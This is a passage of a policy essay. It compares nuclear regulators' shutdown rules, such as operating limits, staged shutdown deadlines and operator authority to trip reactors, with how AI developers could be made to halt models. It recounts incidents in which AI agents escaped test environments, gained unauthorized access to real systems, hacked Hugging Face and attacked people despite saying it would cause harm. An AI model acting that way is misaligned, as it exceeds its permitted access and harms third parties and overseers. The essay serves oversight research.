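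Anthropic would still have had a supplier's responsibility for what it delivered. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation for AISI. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI could stop its own runs, but it could not retrain Mythos 5 or protect its other users. If the fault were dangerous enough to require a halt everywhere, the duty to halt would fall on Anthropic.

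AISI also partly faulted its own preparation. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions. In nuclear terms, AISI had relied on its supplier's work without planning for that work to fail. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) took the stricter view that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

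AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. If Parliament gave it the power to order developers to stop, the IAEA's rule on state-run plants would become relevant, because AISI would be running some of the most hazardous tests in the country while enforcing the rules on everyone else's. Another body would have to either supervise AISI's tests or hold the power to order a halt.

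The operator can also be hard to identify when an outside partner builds a developer's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. The partner was better placed to notice the faulty connection, while Anthropic, which supplied the models and had records of the runs, was better placed to notice what the models were doing.

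If Anthropic launched the runs, the nuclear rule would make it the operator and the partner a contractor, whose mistake would not reduce Anthropic's responsibility. But who the operator was made little practical difference to these runs, because Anthropic found the incidents only later, by searching its records. It found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth, which dated from January, in August. Such a search can reveal a fault in a model, but it happens much too late to stop a run.

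### When anyone can run the model

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Each person who runs a copy then decides when it runs, sees what it does and can turn it off. The test therefore makes each person the operator of their own copy, but this does little to help a regulator halt the model. If 10,000 people each ran a copy and 99.9 per cent obeyed an order to stop, ten copies would still be running. Many of these operators would be individuals whom no regulator could find, let alone license.

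After releasing a model's weights publicly, the developer fails all three parts of the test because it can no longer see the copies, stop them or decide whether they run. Yet it would be odd if publishing a dangerous model freed a company from a duty it would still have if it had locked the model away. Nuclear law would treat publication as an attempt to transfer responsibility without the regulator's approval. To approve the transfer, the regulator would have to know who was receiving the weights and whether the recipients were competent to control them, and it cannot know either with a public download.

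The IAEA's provision for orphan sources offers a second approach, because it requires governments to control radioactive sources even if they have never been under regulatory control. A state could similarly monitor the use of published model weights and prepare defences against it. But inspectors can remove a lost radioactive source once they find it, whereas finding one copy of a model leaves the other copies in use.

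For an open-weight model, the decision to publish is the last point at which one organization can prevent the harm. A duty to halt would have to apply then, as a duty not to release a model that might later need to be stopped. This is a heavy demand, because the developer must foresee dangers that the developer of a closed model could deal with as they appeared.

A rule that kept open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 off the internet would have made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the July attack on its systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, so no outside company could refuse the work and none of the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

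A rule in one country would also not bind developers in another. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a developer halted a closed model because it was too good at hacking, an open model might offer much the same ability within a year. A halt would achieve more if the problem were specific to that model, such as a tendency to ignore its instructions, because other developers' models might not share it.

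## Limits set in advance that require a shutdown

A company that knows it is the operator may still not know when to stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff considered an alert and advised that the run could continue. People who have to make that judgement during an incident will often find a reason to wait. Nuclear operators make much of the decision before the plant starts, when nothing has gone wrong. They write down the conditions under which the plant may run, what staff must do if it fails to meet one, and how many hours they have to do it.

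### From a general duty to a number

Under Requirement 6 of the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the operating organization must run its plant within a set of operational limits and conditions. It derives them from the plant's safety analysis, and the regulator assesses and approves them before operation begins. The set consists of safety limits, safety system settings, conditions for normal operation, tests, and required actions.

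A safety limit is a value beyond which a barrier against the release of radioactivity might fail. In a typical Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, the water that cools the core normally circulates at about 154 bar, and the safety limit is about 189 bar. Safety system settings are the values at which automatic equipment acts. The same reactor shuts down automatically at about 164 bar, which leaves room for the pressure to keep rising briefly afterward and for small instrument errors.

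The conditions for normal operation cover equipment as well as measurements. They may require two working emergency pumps, even though one would be enough in an accident. Staff test the pumps at fixed intervals because a standby pump can be broken for months without anyone noticing. When staff find a condition unmet, they must take the required actions by a set deadline.

In American law, section 50.36 of the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956, since amended) sets out what a licensee must do when a reactor breaches each kind of limit. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. The rule is less strict for a limiting condition for operation, which is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If the reactor does not meet this condition, the licensee must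 shut it down or follow a remedy that its technical specifications permit, until the reactor meets the condition again.

Limiting conditions usually apply well before there is any danger. A plant with one of its two emergency pumps out of service could still cope with an accident, but only if the other pump worked. According to an NRC notice, the conditions require every redundant part of a safety system to work so that the plant can withstand a single failure. Once the plant has lost that spare capacity, the licensee has a fixed time to bring it to a safe condition.

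For an AI developer, the closest counterpart is probably a condition on monitoring and containment. A developer might have to stop its agents whenever their monitoring system fails or it finds a gap in the barrier between them and the internet, even if no agent has done anything wrong. AISI had no system for monitoring its July evaluation as it ran, so it could not have started the evaluation under such a condition. The advantage of this kind of condition is that nobody needs to predict what a model will do.

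A shutdown limit for AI developers would also need to define carefully when monitoring counts as "working". In its standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the NRC counts equipment as operable only if it can do its specified job and the power, cooling, instruments and controls it needs can also do their jobs. A pump with no faults of its own is inoperable if its cooling water has failed. By the same reasoning, a monitoring program that runs without faults is inoperable if half of the agents' records never reach it, or if nobody is on duty to read the alerts.

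### Thirty-seven hours to a cold reactor

Suppose a plant has two pumps for spraying cooling water inside the reactor building after an accident, and its specifications allow 72 hours to repair one of them. One pump fails, and 24 hours later, before it is repaired, the other fails too. If the specifications contain no remedy for the loss of both, a default rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies, and the licensee must shut down the reactor in stages.

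| Hours allowed | Deadline | What the licensee must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 08:00 | A senior operator determines that the plant does not meet the condition |
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Begun action to shut down |
| 7 | Monday 15:00 | Reached hot standby: chain reaction stopped, cooling water still at about 177°C or more |
| 13 | Monday 21:00 | Reached hot shutdown: water between about 93°C and 177°C |
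| 37 | Tuesday 21:00 | Reached cold shutdown: water at about 93°C or less |

The staff could trip the reactor in seconds, but they do not need to, because the plant has lost a protection against an accident and no accident has happened. A gradual shutdown puts less strain on hot metal parts and gives the grid's controllers time to find other power. If the staff reach hot standby early, at 11:00, they still have until 21:00 to reach hot shutdown, so they have no reason to slow down to save time for the next step.

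The licensee can end the shutdown early if it meets the condition again, or if a remedy whose time limit has not expired becomes available. For example, if engineers repair the second pump by noon on Monday, the plant is back to one broken pump, for which the specifications allow 72 hours. The NRC explains in its notes on the rule that the 72 hours run from the moment the first pump failed, so the licensee has only the remaining 44 hours, until 08:00 on Wednesday.

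Under the NRC's specifications, the timetable normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the condition. This is a weakness, because the timetable does not start if nobody has found the fault or the operator has not yet acknowledged it. Regular tests reduce the risk of undetected faults, but acknowledgement depends on the operator's honesty and the inspectors' attention.

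OpenAI's July incident shows how much the effect of a shutdown deadline depends on when the countdown starts. The break-in at Hugging Face began more than two days after the agents got back onto the internet. If OpenAI had noticed their escape when it happened, even a deadline as long as the one for cooling a reactor would have required it to stop them before the break-in.

An AI rule would still need shorter times, because agents can do a lot of damage in 37 hours. It would also need something like a safety system setting. A reactor's staff can take a day and a half to deal with a broken pump because automatic equipment will shut the reactor down within seconds if the pressure rises too far. A developer that wanted as much time to investigate would need software that automatically suspended any agent that crossed a network boundary or used a password it wasn't permitted to use.

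### When the licensee may depart from a limit

No set of limits can cover every emergency. For example, the specifications might forbid staff to drain a tank below a stated level when that tank holds the only water within reach that could cool the core. In an emergency, section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets the licensee take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification, if the action is needed immediately to protect the public and no adequate action that complies is immediately apparent. Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. The licensee must also tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour.

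This exception lets the licensee break a rule to protect safety, but not to avoid losing revenue. An AI equivalent might let a developer keep a suspended model running on one isolated machine if it needed the model to trace what other copies had done, but would not let it keep the model on sale because customers were complaining.

The other kind of flexibility requires the regulator's consent. A licensee may find that a repair will take six hours longer than its specifications allow, and that shutting down and restarting the reactor would be riskier than waiting. It can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, an agreement not to enforce the requirement for a short period. The licensee has to explain why the delay would not increase the risk to the public and what it will do in the meantime. It remains out of compliance, and the NRC can still penalize it for whatever caused the problem.

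A nuclear operator on shift can depart from the limits only in an emergency, and a licensee that wants more time before shutting down has to persuade a regulator that doesn't share in its profits. AI developers mostly grant their own extensions. A developer with a good reason to delay a shutdown briefly ought to be able to do so, and a limit with no exceptions might force companies to stop a useful system at a bad time. But if the developer alone decides whether its reason is good enough, the limit is not much firmer than the general duty to halt that it was supposed to make specific.

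### Defects that the limits do not clearly cover

Many problems at a plant don't obviously breach a limit. For example, engineers might discover that a supplier used weaker bolts than the design required on an emergency pump's supports. The pump passes its tests, but nobody knows whether it would still work after an earthquake, and the analysis will take a week.

The technical specifications do not mention bolts, but they require the pump to be operable, so the senior operator has to decide whether it is. Under NRC guidance, the licensee does not need certainty, only a reasonable expectation, supported by evidence, that the pump would do its job. If it has one, the plant can run while the engineers finish the analysis. If not, the operator must declare the pump inoperable, and the time limit for an inoperable pump begins. There is no category for equipment that might or might not work. An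 operator who remains uneasy may stop the reactor without waiting for the engineers.

The method replaces a vague worry with a yes-or-no question that a named person must answer. Its drawback is that "reasonable expectation" leaves room for optimism. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association has a stricter rule in its reference levels for existing reactors. If the plant behaves in an unpredicted way, or staff cannot confirm that it is within its limits, they must act without delay to bring it to a safe and stable state.

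Applied literally to AI, the second half of that rule would stop every model, because they all do things that nobody predicted. The rule would have to be narrower, such as one covering only unpredicted conduct that crosses a boundary the operator has set. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its agents on 5 July, when it found that they had taken over an internal service, before it understood how they had done it.

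The first half transfers more easily. A developer that cannot tell whether its agents are inside their limits would have to stop them until it can. This puts the burden of poor monitoring on the company that can improve it.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have written their own limits, which mostly concern what a model can do. The main ones are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in force since July; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version); and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 versions). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers that sign it, as all three companies have, can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

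| | What triggers a stop | Who measures | Time allowed | What must stop | Changes and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No automatic trigger; capability thresholds call for stronger protections and safety arguments | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | None stated | Nothing automatically | Anthropic may revise the policy; some commitments apply only if rivals take similar steps |
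| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI; an internal group advises and company leaders decide | None stated | Deployment at "High"; further development too at "Critical" | OpenAI may revise it, and may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" without adequate protections | Google DeepMind | None stated | Mainly release; for some research abilities, large-scale internal use | The company may revise it; adoption may depend on what other developers do |
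| EU code | Risk that the developer finds unacceptable, or expects to become so soon | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | None stated for stopping; days for reporting serious incidents | Development, release or use, until the risk is acceptable | The developer may update its own criteria and must justify this to the EU's AI Office; no exception for rivals |

To use its exception for rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

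None of these documents contains a timetable like the 37-hour one. A developer that finds a model has exceeded a limit knows roughly what it must not do next, such as release the model, but has no deadline for shutting down running copies. The lack of a deadline matters a good deal for a model that thousands of companies already use, and less for one that is still in the laboratory and has not yet done anything.

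A developer doing its own measurements is not in itself a problem, since a nuclear licensee also tests its own pumps. But the licensee tests them against values that the regulator has approved, and it needs the NRC's approval to change its technical specifications. The EU code comes closest to this arrangement, because the Commission can question a developer's criteria for acceptable risk and has legal powers to restrict a model or have it withdrawn, but the developer still sets those criteria itself.

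According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

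In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's promises. A defender of the change replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments. The same writer conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A limit that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is not much like a licence condition, even if the company adopted it sincerely.

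To explain the change, Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. Reactors don't pose this problem, because a licensee that shuts down a faulty plant makes the public safer without making neighbouring plants more dangerous.

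Competition from other developers is a serious consideration in deciding whether to build a more capable model, but a poor reason to leave a misbehaving system running. If a bank's AI agent is wrongly moving customers' money, stopping it protects those customers whatever other developers are doing. A rule could therefore require an immediate halt when a system is out of control, with no exception for competition, while governments and companies continue to debate how to slow the wider race. The frameworks treat the two decisions together, and have extended their weaker commitment on halting development to shutting down systems that are out of control.

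Recent events also show that a developer can declare a threshold met without having to stop. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it counts as met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. The company did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but it was uncertain. Declaring the threshold met in advance was cautious, and it resembles a limiting condition that applies before the danger arrives. But under the policy, the declaration led to stronger protections and a more demanding safety argument, not a shutdown.

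On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause of that kind still lets a company train models and use them internally, which is where OpenAI's agents did their damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong, and so far doing so has been voluntary.

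### A limit on how well a model predicts

On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit that all developers could share. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

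Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random from eight options. Lower is better. Developers calculate the figure on text the model has not seen. It reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

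A limit on perplexity has advantages. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer might know before the end of a run that the model was on course to cross the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thought a perplexity limit much better than a limit on computing power, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same computers.

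Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in this one. The first is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the figures behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

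Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. The third is that companies kept from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use a pause to find better ways to train and be ready to move faster when it ended.

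Comparing companies would also be difficult because, as Mowshowitz notes, models that divide text differently get different scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but differences in training data would remain.

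The history of OpenAI's models is perhaps the strongest evidence against basing a limit on perplexity alone. On the company's chart, according to Mowshowitz, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of the advances that now worry people. Some of the flatness may be due to OpenAI's measurement, which used a small sample of unseen text.

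A reactor's pressure limit works because engineers can calculate roughly what pressure the metal will withstand. Nobody can yet calculate which abilities will appear at a given perplexity, so any perplexity limit would be partly a guess, and OpenAI has not proposed one. Constantin points out that the essay does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or describe what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. The essay proposes the equivalent of a pressure gauge but leaves the limit, the tests and the required actions for later.

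The two companies are closer than the dispute over perplexity suggests, because both would make monitoring part of the test. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan, according to 凤凰网科技, wants developers to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule that a developer may not run a model it can no longer monitor would be closer to a limiting condition than any ceiling on intelligence, and it could apply to less capable models than either company has in mind.

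Pachocki does not think developers should wait for a perfect measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose when to pause and could choose when to resume.

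### What counts as stopped

A duty to stop also needs a definition of "stopped". The NRC's specifications define cold shutdown by conditions that anyone with the instruments can check. The cooling water must be at about 93°C or less, and each generation of neutrons must be less than 99 per cent as large as the one before, which means the chain reaction is dying away. The plant still needs cooling because the fuel gives off decay heat, but the staff know how much to expect.

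When staff calculate how firmly the reactor is shut down, they must make the pessimistic assumption that the most effective control rod is stuck fully outside the core. They may drop this assumption only after two independent checks have shown that every rod is in.

A developer could adopt the same habit. Had OpenAI done so in July, it would have assumed that it had missed a running copy of its research model until two separate checks, such as its own list of running models and its cloud providers' usage records, both showed that none was left. These checks would probably have caught the version that OpenAI at first overlooked, though they would not find a stolen copy on somebody else's computers.

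Even a complete count of copies would not show that the danger had passed, because an agent's actions can have effects after it is shut down. Switching off the bank's agent does not reverse a payment it has already sent, stop a program it set to run overnight, or disable a password it gave away. When AISI ended its runs in July, outsiders still had any code the agents had sent them. An AI agent is therefore in a safe state only when the operator has also dealt with these remaining effects, which requires a full record of what the agent did.

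Stopping everything at once may occasionally cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave some in neither the old system nor the new one. Reactor operators face a similar problem and shut down in two stages. They can end the chain reaction in seconds, then cool the plant over hours. An AI operator could likewise block an agent's access to the outside world immediately, then let people or simpler software finish or reverse the tasks it had begun.

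A reactor that has been shut down becomes easier to keep safe over time because its decay heat keeps falling, whereas a stopped model remains just as capable. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough computing power can restart it years later, so it stays in a safe state only as long as the developer keeps every copy secure.

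## Who may stop the plant inside the operating organization

Written limits work only if somebody acts on them. A licensee is an organization, so it can stop a reactor only through its employees, and the people in the control room are not its directors. It has to decide in advance which employees may stop the reactor and make sure they are not afraid to.

### From the board to the control room

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires an operating policy that puts safety above everything else, including production targets and project schedules. The document also lets the licensee delegate authority to the plant's managers. Its companion guide, *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out who holds that authority on each shift.

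The shift supervisor takes over the plant manager's responsibilities outside normal working hours and should have the authority to resolve any problem that might affect safety without asking for permission. At least one authorized operator should be at the controls at all times. The control-room operators' duties include tripping the reactor if the automatic trip fails or whenever the procedures call for it.

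In paragraph 4.33, the IAEA also addresses cases that the procedures don't cover. It says operators who meet unexpected or uncertain conditions should be able to reduce power or trip the reactor "without fear of blame". If they don't have time to work out what is happening, they should first put the plant in a known safe condition.

Each shift also has a safety engineer or technical adviser, who monitors the plant independently and advises the supervisor but does not run the shift. Outgoing staff stay until their replacements have clearly accepted the duty, so somebody always has the authority to stop the plant.

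The licensee delegates the power to decide but keeps the prime responsibility for safety. A supervisor's decision not to trip a reactor is the licensee's decision, because an organization can decide only through its people. If the decision was bad, the licensee can't defend itself by blaming the supervisor, whom it chose and trained. Some countries license individual operators, who may then have to answer for their own conduct too, but this doesn't reduce the licensee's responsibility.

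An AI developer under the same rule could not excuse itself by saying that an on-call engineer had misjudged an alert. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not have to stop, that was OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI was also at fault if the staff lacked the training or information to make it well.

### Why an operator might hesitate

A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses 24,000 megawatt-hours if it is shut down for a day. At 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, that is worth about 1 million dollars. The clean-up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, cost about 1 billion dollars. If these were the only costs, the company should shut down the reactor for a day whenever the chance of such an accident was above 1 in 1,000.

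The operator's personal costs are different. Suppose that an unnecessary trip would do some harm, b, to the operator's career, and that an accident would do 19 times as much harm, B. If p is the chance of an accident, tripping is better for the operator when

(1 − p) × b < p × B, which means p > b/(b + B) = 1/20.

This operator would keep running the reactor at a 4 per cent risk of an accident, 40 times the risk at which the company should stop. If nobody blames operators for unnecessary trips, b is zero and they have no personal reason to wait.

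Real operators don't calculate like this, and they have strong reasons of their own to avoid an accident. But the example shows why the rule has to protect trips that turn out to be unnecessary, since protecting only the justified ones would leave b unchanged.

The rule also has a drawback. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) point out in *Learning by Accident?* that sudden trips put extreme stress on a plant's equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. Operators therefore need good training and procedures as well as protection from blame.

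### Does counting trips discourage them?

A regulator can create the same fear as a manager. In April 2000 the NRC introduced a new system of reactor oversight that combined inspections with numerical performance indicators. One of them was the number of unplanned trips for every 7,000 hours in which the chain reaction was running, which is about a year's operation:

indicator = trips in the last four quarters ÷ running hours in those quarters × 7,000

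A reactor that ran for 7,000 hours and tripped three times scores 3. Above 3, the plant loses its "green" rating and the NRC inspects it more closely. The indicator includes trips by hand, so an operator at a plant with three trips would know that the plant would lose its rating if it tripped once more. Operators made 67 of the 178 trips from power in 1998 and 1999 by hand, or 38 per cent, according to Spector (2000) in *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*.

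Three weeks before the system began, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual trips out. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) contains the commissioners' replies. Chairman Meserve was reluctant to change the indicator on the eve of its introduction but asked for a quick review. Commissioner Merrifield had raised the question with many plant managers over the previous year, and none had been concerned. Commissioner Diaz wanted the NRC to look at why an operator had tripped the reactor instead of just counting the trip. He also wanted licensees to understand that, "PIs or no PIs, theirs is the responsibility for safety actions". (A PI is a performance indicator.)

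If the NRC had left out manual trips, it would have missed more than a third of all trips, and operators could have improved their plant's score by tripping the reactor manually just before the automatic system acted. Counting both kinds equally gives operators no reason to wait for the automatic system when a trip is certain. It discourages them from stopping the reactor only when they think they might resolve the problem without a trip, but those are the uncertain cases in which the IAEA wants them to feel free to stop.

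Industry and the NRC then tried a replacement measure. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), it counted unplanned shutdowns instead of trips, including any shutdown in response to abnormal conditions if the chain reaction ended within 15 minutes of the first step. Plants with a total of 21 reactors volunteered for a six-month pilot.

The pilot did not help much because the plants reported the same eight events under both definitions, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002). When NRC staff checked all 92 trips at American plants in 2000, they found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but nobody could find a simple wording for the other seven. The NRC kept the old indicator. The new one would not have removed the original worry either, because a manual trip would usually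 still have counted against the plant.

The pilot didn't settle whether operators had hesitated, because a count of trips leaves out cases where an operator should have tripped the reactor but did not, and the problem passed. One could compare the share of manual trips before and after April 2000. A clear fall from 38 per cent would suggest that operators had begun to wait, though better equipment could also change the share.

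*Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) confirms that the main indicator still counts manual and automatic trips alike. Riti wrote the paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which now wants the NRC to drop a second indicator, for trips with complications, but does not object to the main one in the paper. After 26 years, the industry seems able to tolerate the count.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by publishing how often each developer had halted a system and treating a high number as a bad sign. It would do better to follow Diaz's suggestion and count the conditions that warranted a halt, whether or not anyone ordered one, and measure how long staff took to respond. A developer could then improve its score only by having fewer dangerous conditions or by stopping sooner.

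### EDF closes its own reactors

Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all 56 of France's power reactors, showed in 2021 that a licensee will sometimes shut down reactors on a large scale without being ordered to. During a scheduled inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, ultrasonic tests found signs of cracks in the pipes of the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor during an accident to stop the chain reaction and cool the core.

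| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October 2021 | EDF tells the regulator, ASN, about the signs at Civaux 1 |
| November 2021 | EDF shuts Civaux 2 to inspect it ahead of schedule and finds similar signs |
| 15 December 2021 | EDF reports that laboratory tests have confirmed stress corrosion, a form of cracking in metal under tension |
| 16 and 18 December 2021 | EDF shuts Chooz B2 and B1, which have the same design |
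| 31 January 2022 | Five reactors are shut, including Penly 1, which has a different design |
| May 2022 | Twelve reactors are shut for inspection |
| 26 July 2022 | ASN accepts EDF's strategy for inspecting the rest |

The dates of the Chooz closures come from NucNet's *EDF Shuts Down Chooz Reactors Following Discovery Of Pipe Faults At Civaux* (2021), and the May total from NEI Magazine (2022).

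EDF made the decision to close the reactors. In *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* (2021), the regulator, ASN, called the closures appropriate "given EDF's prime responsibility for safety". ASN's technical adviser, IRSN (2021), also considered them satisfactory for safety, because nobody could yet rule out a fault common to the whole design.

EDF's earlier test results for the two Chooz reactors were not reassuring. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) explains that the inspectors had been looking for cracks caused by temperature changes, using a method that was less good at finding stress corrosion, and had classified some signals as spurious. After stress corrosion was detected at Civaux, EDF shut both Chooz reactors to check again and began re-examining old results from all its other reactors. An AI developer that discovers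 a new kind of misbehaviour could likewise re-examine alerts that its staff had dismissed.

EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* reports that the company identified 16 reactors as the most susceptible, and that its nuclear output fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 23 per cent, to 279. EDF's *2022 Management Report* (2023) attributes the fall essentially to the inspections and repairs, and estimates that it reduced operating profit before depreciation by 29.1 billion euros. EDF had to buy replacement electricity in a year when the average French market price was about two and a half times that of 2021.

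When EDF closed the Chooz reactors, it did not know that it would lose 29 billion euros. It expected the closures to reduce output by about 1 terawatt-hour by the end of 2021, and the energy price crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine had not yet happened. The French state also owned most of the company and helped to finance it, so its managers had less reason to fear bankruptcy than those of a private company would. And ASN could have ordered the closures if EDF had refused. EDF's conduct is therefore good evidence that a licensee can act first, but weaker evidence that one would do so if it knew it would lose that much. Still, EDF kept inspecting and repairing reactors through 2022, when it could see how much each month without them was costing.

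EDF could close a reactor on its own decision, but it needed ASN's approval to restart one after the repairs. This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is sensible when the people who want to restart are losing money. OpenAI needed no such approval when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

### Do owners with more to lose stop less often?

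American electricity reform in the late 1990s provides some broader evidence on how profit affects safety. Until then, most reactors belonged to utilities whose prices the states regulated. They then sold almost half the reactors to independent companies that had to earn their income in the electricity market. The new owners had more to gain from each extra hour of operation, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

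Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences, comparing the change at reactors after their sale with the change over the same period at reactors that kept their owners. If, for example, incidents fell from 2.0 to 1.2 a year at the sold reactors and from 2.0 to 1.6 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale and the end of price regulation would be a fall of 0.4 a year. Using several measures of safety, Hausman found that the sold reactors became safer and also generated more electricity.

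Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that operating performance rose by 10 per cent, mainly because outages became shorter. A likely explanation is that the faults that make a reactor dangerous often also shut it down, so an owner who loses money during every outage has a reason to prevent those faults.

Neither result shows directly whether the owners stopped when they should have. Shorter outages may come from better planning or from hurried repairs, and a plant may trip less often because it has fewer faults or because its operators are more reluctant to stop it. David and colleagues face the same difficulty in their study of Three Mile Island. They used a hazard model to estimate how likely a running plant is to have an unplanned outage at a given moment, and found that the risk fell after the accident. The drop probably reflects real improvements,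 since the accident had badly frightened the whole industry, but the rate alone cannot show how operators behaved in doubtful cases.

The reassuring part of the American evidence may not apply to AI. A faulty reactor often stops earning money, but an AI system can keep earning while it does harm. OpenAI's agents kept working throughout their attack on Hugging Face. An AI company that cares only about revenue would have good reason to prevent crashes, but much less reason to look for misconduct its customers had not noticed.

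### Who can stop a model at an AI company

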